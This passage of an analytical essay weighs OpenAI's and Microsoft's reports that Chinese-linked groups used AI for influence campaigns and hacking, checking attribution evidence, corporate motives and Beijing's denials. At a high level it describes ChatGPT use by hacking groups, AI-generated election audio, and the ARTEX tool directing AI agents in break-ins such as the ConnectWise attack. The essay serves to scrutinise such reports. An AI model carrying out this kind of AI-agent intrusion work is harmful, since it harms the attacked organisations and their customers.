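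Staff have an obvious motive to inflate such figures, but some of the user's figures were unflattering. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi campaign's accounts within days. In another update, the user reported more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or about 0.3 percent, got over 300 shares or comments. Someone trying to impress a superior would be unlikely to invent such a low figure.

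The YouTube videos OpenAI found each had fewer than ten views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The harassment of dissidents may have done more damage. The user reported that some dissidents had lost followers or stopped posting. OpenAI warned against taking these claims lightly, although several of the targets it checked were still active.

OpenAI did not explain how it connected the user to the police, and "associated with" could describe an officer, a contractor or a clerk. The chats offer some support for the connection, because the user wrote about interrogations and quoted a security official. In 2023, Meta had also attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and US prosecutors accused Chinese police officers of similar campaigns against dissidents. If the status reports are genuine, they are much better evidence of state direction than the Sneer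 Review paperwork, but only OpenAI has seen the documents. Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* calls the user a law enforcement official without noting the uncertainty. The headline of Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) does not mention an individual user.

In the same report, OpenAI was much more cautious about a group of accounts that drafted emails to US state officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. The users wrote their prompts in simplified characters, which are standard on the mainland, rather than the traditional ones normally used in Hong Kong. This undermines their cover story, but OpenAI said only that the accounts were likely from China.

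### Mao Ning's reply and the missing exchange

Savov reports in *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations* that the foreign ministry's Mao Ning told the regular press conference on 26 February that she was "not familiar with what you mentioned" and did "not see any basis for this accusation". Her reply resembles Lin Jian's answer about Anthropic three months earlier and does not address the hashtags or the website.

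The exchange is missing from the ministry's official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* (2026), which has only three questions, about the German chancellor's visit, Iran and North Korea. It is also missing from a copy of the transcript on the website of China's consulate in Cebu, in the Philippines, though that copy is not an independent record.

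Bloomberg's quotation is nevertheless credible. The story on its own site, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), is timed at 3:49 pm in Beijing and includes the start of Mao's answer. The two copies of the transcript are timed at 5:00 and 5:36 pm, so Bloomberg had the quotation before the transcript was out. It also attributed the words to a named official at a public event. The ministry most likely left the exchange out of the transcript.

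The ministry gave no reason for the omission, and it has published other denials. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026), the transcript from a day earlier, includes Mao's statement that a US accusation about nuclear tests was "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless". The ministry had also published Lin's reply about Anthropic. One omission doesn't show how often the ministry leaves out questions, but it does mean that a reporter may have asked about OpenAI even when the transcript has no such question, as in June 2025.

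### June 2026: data centres and tariffs

On 10 June 2026, OpenAI reported on two groups of accounts that had joined American arguments about technology. The title, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), makes a stronger claim than the text, in which OpenAI calls both groups "likely originating from China".

Users in the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign prompted ChatGPT in simplified Chinese for comments and comic strips blaming data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. Probably fake accounts on X posted these alongside links to genuine news stories. In the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, users requested cartoons mocking Donald Trump's trade policy and specified that Xi Jinping not appear in them.

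OpenAI thought the data-centre users were "likely part of a social media operations team at a private Chinese technology company" with provincial governments as clients. The evidence it described was mostly work reports that the users uploaded or had ChatGPT edit. One was a plan for Facebook that covered building believable everyday personas, buying advertisements, and keeping backup accounts in case Facebook closed the originals. This is good evidence of a professional team, but OpenAI quoted no passage that identifies the company or any client. Although it had named Comm&Sense a year earlier, it did not name this company, so nobody outside OpenAI can look for the company's government contracts.

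Even if OpenAI is right about the company, a client may have paid for something other than the data-centre posts. The same users tried to generate insults against Li Ying, the dissident known as Teacher Li. The law-enforcement user had also described harassing him. A Chinese police force has a more obvious reason to pay for those insults than a provincial government has to pay for posts about American electricity prices, and OpenAI published no order for the posts. The campaign is probably linked to China, but OpenAI did not show that it was state-sponsored.

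There is less evidence about Tech and Tariffs. Its users asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai, which sounds like police work. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood websites with coordinated comments. OpenAI said it could not establish which institution they belonged to.

Neither campaign seems to have persuaded anyone. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which is for operations that stay on one platform and do not spread, though it wrote in the same report that the data-centre users' content went to several platforms.

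OpenAI connected Tech and Tariffs to another network, whose accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data. Accounts from both networks had quoted the same tweet within hours of each other. X appears to have suspended all of those accounts without prompting from OpenAI, which is a little independent evidence that they were fake. But X did not say who ran them, and its owner, xAI, did not answer Reuters' request for comment.

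The Chinese embassy in Washington replied only after a reporter asked. It had not yet answered an email when Reuters published an early version of *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026). In a later version, published by The Standard under the same title, the embassy said it was not familiar with OpenAI's research but that "we firmly oppose any groundless attacks or smears against China". It added that Beijing wanted AI to be "a force for good". The reply was general and did not address either campaign.

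In Beijing the next day, AFP asked Lin Jian about 13 internet domains seized by US authorities, who alleged that Chinese intelligence had used them to get information from Americans with security clearances. Lin said he was not familiar with the matter and called the "Chinese spy" narrative "totally baseless", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 11, 2026* (2026). The transcript has no question about OpenAI, so his answer was not a reply to the company, though it is easy to mistake for one.

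### OpenAI's stake in the data-centre debate

OpenAI needs data centres to train and run its models, so it benefits if Americans see opposition to the centres as foreign meddling. Its report called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) notes that the accusation echoed recent rhetoric from others in the tech industry.

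If OpenAI wanted to discredit its opponents by making up or exaggerating the campaign, it had little reason to report that the posts had almost no effect and drew on existing public concerns. "The debate existed already", Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. A poll cited in the same article found that 32 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area, far more people than these posts can have reached. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) describes the campaign in its headline as using "facts that happen to be true". OpenAI also published screenshots of the posts, which sceptics can examine.

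OpenAI's interest is easier to see in what it chose to emphasise. In June it gave a whole report to two campaigns that it rated as failures, whereas in February it had put seven operations into one report, including a Russian network whose posts spread much further. Rating the campaigns as failures does OpenAI little harm if readers remember only the accusation, and Bloomberg's headline said that the accounts "fuel" the opposition. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded that the Party "works to divide Americans through its United Front organisations", according to Madhyamam's *OpenAI flags China origin accounts using ChatGPT to influence US tech debate*. OpenAI had not attributed either campaign to such an organisation. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* warns that reports like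 this one will feed claims of foreign interference whatever they conclude.

OpenAI's stake is therefore more reason to doubt that the campaigns mattered than that they happened. It is also a reason to want the contractor's name, since the contractor is the only government link OpenAI asserted in the data-centre case.

OpenAI's next reports contained little for Beijing to respond to. Paganini (2026) reported in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* that the company banned Russian accounts in August 2026. In October it exposed one Russian and one Iranian operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated that Russian operation Category 5, four levels above the data-centre and tariff campaigns.

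## Microsoft's reports on AI in Chinese hacking and election influence

Microsoft sells the email, cloud services and operating systems that hackers try to break into, so it can track hacking groups by the traces they leave there. In February 2024, when it accused two Chinese groups of using ChatGPT, it already knew both from their earlier hacking. Its reports on Chinese election influence, from September 2023 and April 2024, drew a longer rebuttal, from academics quoted in a party newspaper.

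### Two known hacking groups on ChatGPT

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI had closed accounts associated with five state-affiliated hacking groups. Two were Chinese groups that Microsoft calls Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon, and the others were Russian, Iranian and North Korean. Charcoal Typhoon had mostly targeted organisations in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal, and had shown interest in critics of China's policies around the world. Salmon Typhoon had a history of targeting US defence contractors, government agencies and companies that work on cryptography.

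Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how each group used the models. Charcoal Typhoon wrote and refined scripts, researched software weaknesses and produced text that was probably meant to trick its targets. It also asked about commands that hackers use once inside a system. Salmon Typhoon mostly used the models like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, prominent people and regional politics. It also used them to translate technical papers, correct code and research ways to hide files and programs on a computer. When it asked for code that seemed malicious, the model declined.

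OpenAI called this kind of help "limited, incremental" because of an earlier test of GPT-4, then its best model. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) says that OpenAI and outside security experts found that GPT-4 added little to what hackers could already do with public tools that did not use AI, and that the five groups' activity was consistent with this finding. The phrase describes what the model could do, not how much the groups gained. Microsoft added that it had not found any significant attacks that used the models.

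### How Microsoft tied the accounts to China

Microsoft collected activity from computers and addresses that it already knew the groups used, then passed this to OpenAI, which looked for misuse of its own service. The attribution to China therefore did not depend on the prompts, many of which would have looked harmless coming from anyone else. Other security companies also track groups that overlap with these two, including one they call APT4 or Maverick Panda, which overlaps with Salmon Typhoon. Researchers can compare Microsoft's account of the groups with that earlier work, but they cannot do this for the group Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

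Outsiders cannot check the link between the groups and the ChatGPT accounts, because neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published the addresses or account details behind it. OpenAI could test Microsoft's lead against its own records, but it was Microsoft's business partner, so its agreement with the findings is not fully independent.

Microsoft was also less specific about the Chinese state than about other states. It linked the Russian group to a numbered unit of Russian military intelligence and the Iranian group to the Revolutionary Guard, but it named no ministry, army unit or contractor for either Chinese group. The term "state-affiliated" is closer in meaning to "China-linked" than to "state-sponsored".

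That label was very important because Microsoft was banning the groups for who they were. Its vice-president Tom Burt told Reuters that the company did not want them to have the technology even if they had broken no law or terms of service.

Liu Pengyu, spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded that China opposed "groundless smears and accusations against China" and wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", according to the Reuters story *Microsoft says hackers from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran using its OpenAI tools* in the South China Morning Post. The quoted words do not mention either group. Russian, Iranian and North Korean diplomats had not answered Reuters when it published the story.

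### Images for American voters and a fake voice in Taiwan

Microsoft made its first accusation about AI and elections on 7 September 2023. Its researchers said they believed they had found a network of fake, Chinese-controlled social media accounts that used AI to try to influence American voters. The accounts posted AI-made images about divisive subjects such as gun violence.

Liu answered that report too, in an email to CNN. He said that "some Western media and think tanks" had accused China of using AI to create fake accounts that spread "so-called 'pro-China' information". He called such remarks "full of prejudice and malicious speculation". His description does not fit the report very well, because Microsoft is neither a news outlet nor a think tank, and the accusation was about influencing American voters rather than praising China.

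Microsoft's next report, on 5 April 2024, described a more specific case from Taiwan's presidential election that January. On election day, a Chinese network posted audio, probably made with AI, in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, seemed to endorse one of the candidates. Gou had dropped out of the race two months earlier. YouTube removed the audio before many people had heard it. Microsoft attributed it to the group behind Spamouflage, an influence operation that later appeared in OpenAI's reports.

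Microsoft had observed the images and the audio. In the same April report, it also forecast that China would try to disrupt that year's elections in the United States, South Korea and India, and would "at a minimum" create and spread AI-generated content that helped its own position. This forecast got much of the attention. Microsoft also said that such content had so far had little effect.

The forecast was hard to get wrong, since a handful of AI-made posts about each election would have met its minimum. The *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025*, the company's annual survey of threats, only partly supports the forecast. It says that during 2024 Chinese actors "spent significant effort collecting intelligence or attempting to influence" the outcomes of elections. This is evidence that Chinese groups were active around elections, but the passage does not mention AI or name the three countries,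 and collecting intelligence about an election is different from interfering in it.

### The rebuttal in *Global Times*

Two days after the April report, *Global Times* published *Microsoft's accusation of China using AI to interfere in foreign elections 'baseless'* (2024). The headline puts "baseless" in quotation marks, but nobody in the article uses the word. The article's only official comments on election interference are older than the report. They are Liu's 2023 email and a January 2024 remark by the foreign ministry's Wang Wenbin, who said China would never interfere in the US presidential election. Wang's remark did not cover South Korea, India or Taiwan.

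The ministry does not seem to have replied directly at its briefing on 8 April, the day after the article. None of the ten questions in the official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on April 8, 2024* (2024), is about Microsoft, AI or election interference. The ministry edits its transcripts, so it could have left out a question on these subjects.

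That left the argument to two academics. Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University said that people all over the world use AI to write text, "so why is China to blame?" He is right that AI-written text does not identify its author. But Microsoft said that Chinese-controlled accounts had used AI, not that using AI showed they were Chinese, and its main examples were images and audio. The article also objects that Microsoft had not proved the accounts were connected to the Chinese government. This is a better objection, because the accusation depends on that connection. In 2023, Microsoft had said only that it "believed" the accounts were Chinese-controlled.

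Yang Xiyu of the China Institute of International Studies, a think tank under the foreign ministry, argued that American companies gain from such reports and, with the US government's help, use national security to hold back foreign competitors. Microsoft does have an interest here, since it competes with Chinese AI companies and sells protection against hackers. Its February report promoted its security product Copilot for Security.

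But Yang went further and said that a report without evidence "proves" that the companies and the government share a chain of interests. A lack of evidence does not prove a motive. His theory also fits the February report poorly, because that report described hackers using the product of Microsoft's own partner, accused three countries that are not serious rivals in AI, and played down the danger. A company trying to discredit Chinese AI would have had more reason to write about Chinese models.

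### What the Digital Defense Reports count

In July 2025, Microsoft found more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, according to Klepper's Associated Press story *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US*. That was more than double the number in July 2024 and more than ten times the number in 2023.

These figures provide little information about China. The chart in the 2025 report counts samples of content by the date they appeared online and combines all the hostile states that Microsoft tracks, so the total could have doubled without any increase from China. Another chart rates Chinese, Iranian and Russian content separately, but it gives only average scores for sophistication and impact. To count a sample, Microsoft also had to judge that AI made the content and that a state was behind it. If Microsoft searched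 harder or got better at recognising AI content, the count would rise even if the amount of propaganda stayed the same. The headline of the Associated Press story mentions cyberattacks, but the count covers only fake content.

The 2025 report's page on Chinese hacking does not mention AI. It describes groups that exploit newly disclosed flaws faster than before and increasingly rely on outside organisations to find weaknesses, write malware and run networks that hide their tracks. This makes state direction harder to establish. Elsewhere, the report predicts that AI will make attribution harder still by blurring the line between state-linked influence campaigns and opportunistic ones.

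The 2026 edition covers July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft introduced it on 1 October in Cox's *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (2026). On the edition's summary page, Microsoft wrote that AI is making attacks faster and cheaper and letting attackers act with more autonomy. None of the ten main findings listed there mentions China. The period covered also ended just before the release of the AI tool behind Microsoft's most serious accusations against Chinese hackers.

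### ARTEX and the accusations of late 2026

Microsoft's view of AI's usefulness to hackers has changed a great deal since OpenAI called that usefulness "limited, incremental". In March 2026, Microsoft still stressed that people chose the targets and made deployment decisions, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack chain*. By then, Anthropic had reported a campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work.

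In July 2026 a Chinese security engineer, Li Puhua, released ARTEX, a free tool that directs AI agents through a break-in, with the stated purpose of letting organisations test their own defences. On 21 October, Microsoft said that a group it calls Storm-0940 had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations and in an attack on ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software. In several cases the hackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, Greig (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. Most of the attempts failed, but the hackers made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and reached more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems, according to Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026).

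ARTEX is a good test of Zhu's argument because anyone can download it. In *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026), Greig reported that Microsoft had also found North Korean groups and criminals using the tool. Neither the use of ARTEX nor its developer's nationality is therefore evidence that a hacker works for China. Microsoft connected the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940 by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise had published from the attack with ones Microsoft had seen in its own investigations. Outsiders can look for those addresses too, but hackers can share or rent them. A match also connects the attack only to Storm-0940, so the group's tie to the Chinese state needs separate evidence.

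News reports have already made that tie sound stronger. The October stories describe Storm-0940 as "aligned" with the Chinese government, which could just mean that the group's work suits Beijing. In November, Greig reported that Microsoft had blamed the ConnectWise attack on "state-backed" hackers and had named Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon as two more Chinese groups that use ARTEX. US agencies had already tied Salt Typhoon to the Chinese state.

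With ARTEX, investigators also lose some of the evidence they had in 2024. It works with any AI model, so hackers no longer need an account with an American company that can read their prompts and shut them out. CrowdStrike reported that a group it calls VAPOR PANDA had combined ARTEX with the Chinese model DeepSeek and another commercial model (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). In such attacks, investigators have to rely more on traces in the victims' networks.

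Greig's October story mentions a denial by the foreign ministry's Mao Ning, but she made it on 8 October, almost two weeks before Microsoft named Storm-0940. Sina's *美公司指控中国个人和机构用AI工具攻击韩国金融机构，外交部回应* (2026) shows that she was answering a Reuters question about CrowdStrike's claim that people and institutions in China had used AI tools to attack South Korean financial firms. Mao gave the stock reply that she did not know the specifics and that China opposes hacking.

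On 4 November, Mao responded to a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that China was "highly likely" to be using AI frequently for hacking by 2028. The forecast resembled Microsoft's 2024 forecast. Mao accused Britain of pouring the "new wine" of suppressing China's AI development into the "old bottle" of cyberattacks, according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims regarding Chinese AI* (2026).

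This is similar to Yang's 2024 argument, but now the ministry itself is making it, and against a government. The argument is more plausible now because reports about ARTEX and DeepSeek can damage the reputation of Chinese AI, which reports about ChatGPT could not. It still does not explain why the addresses in the ConnectWise attack matched those of a group Microsoft was already tracking.
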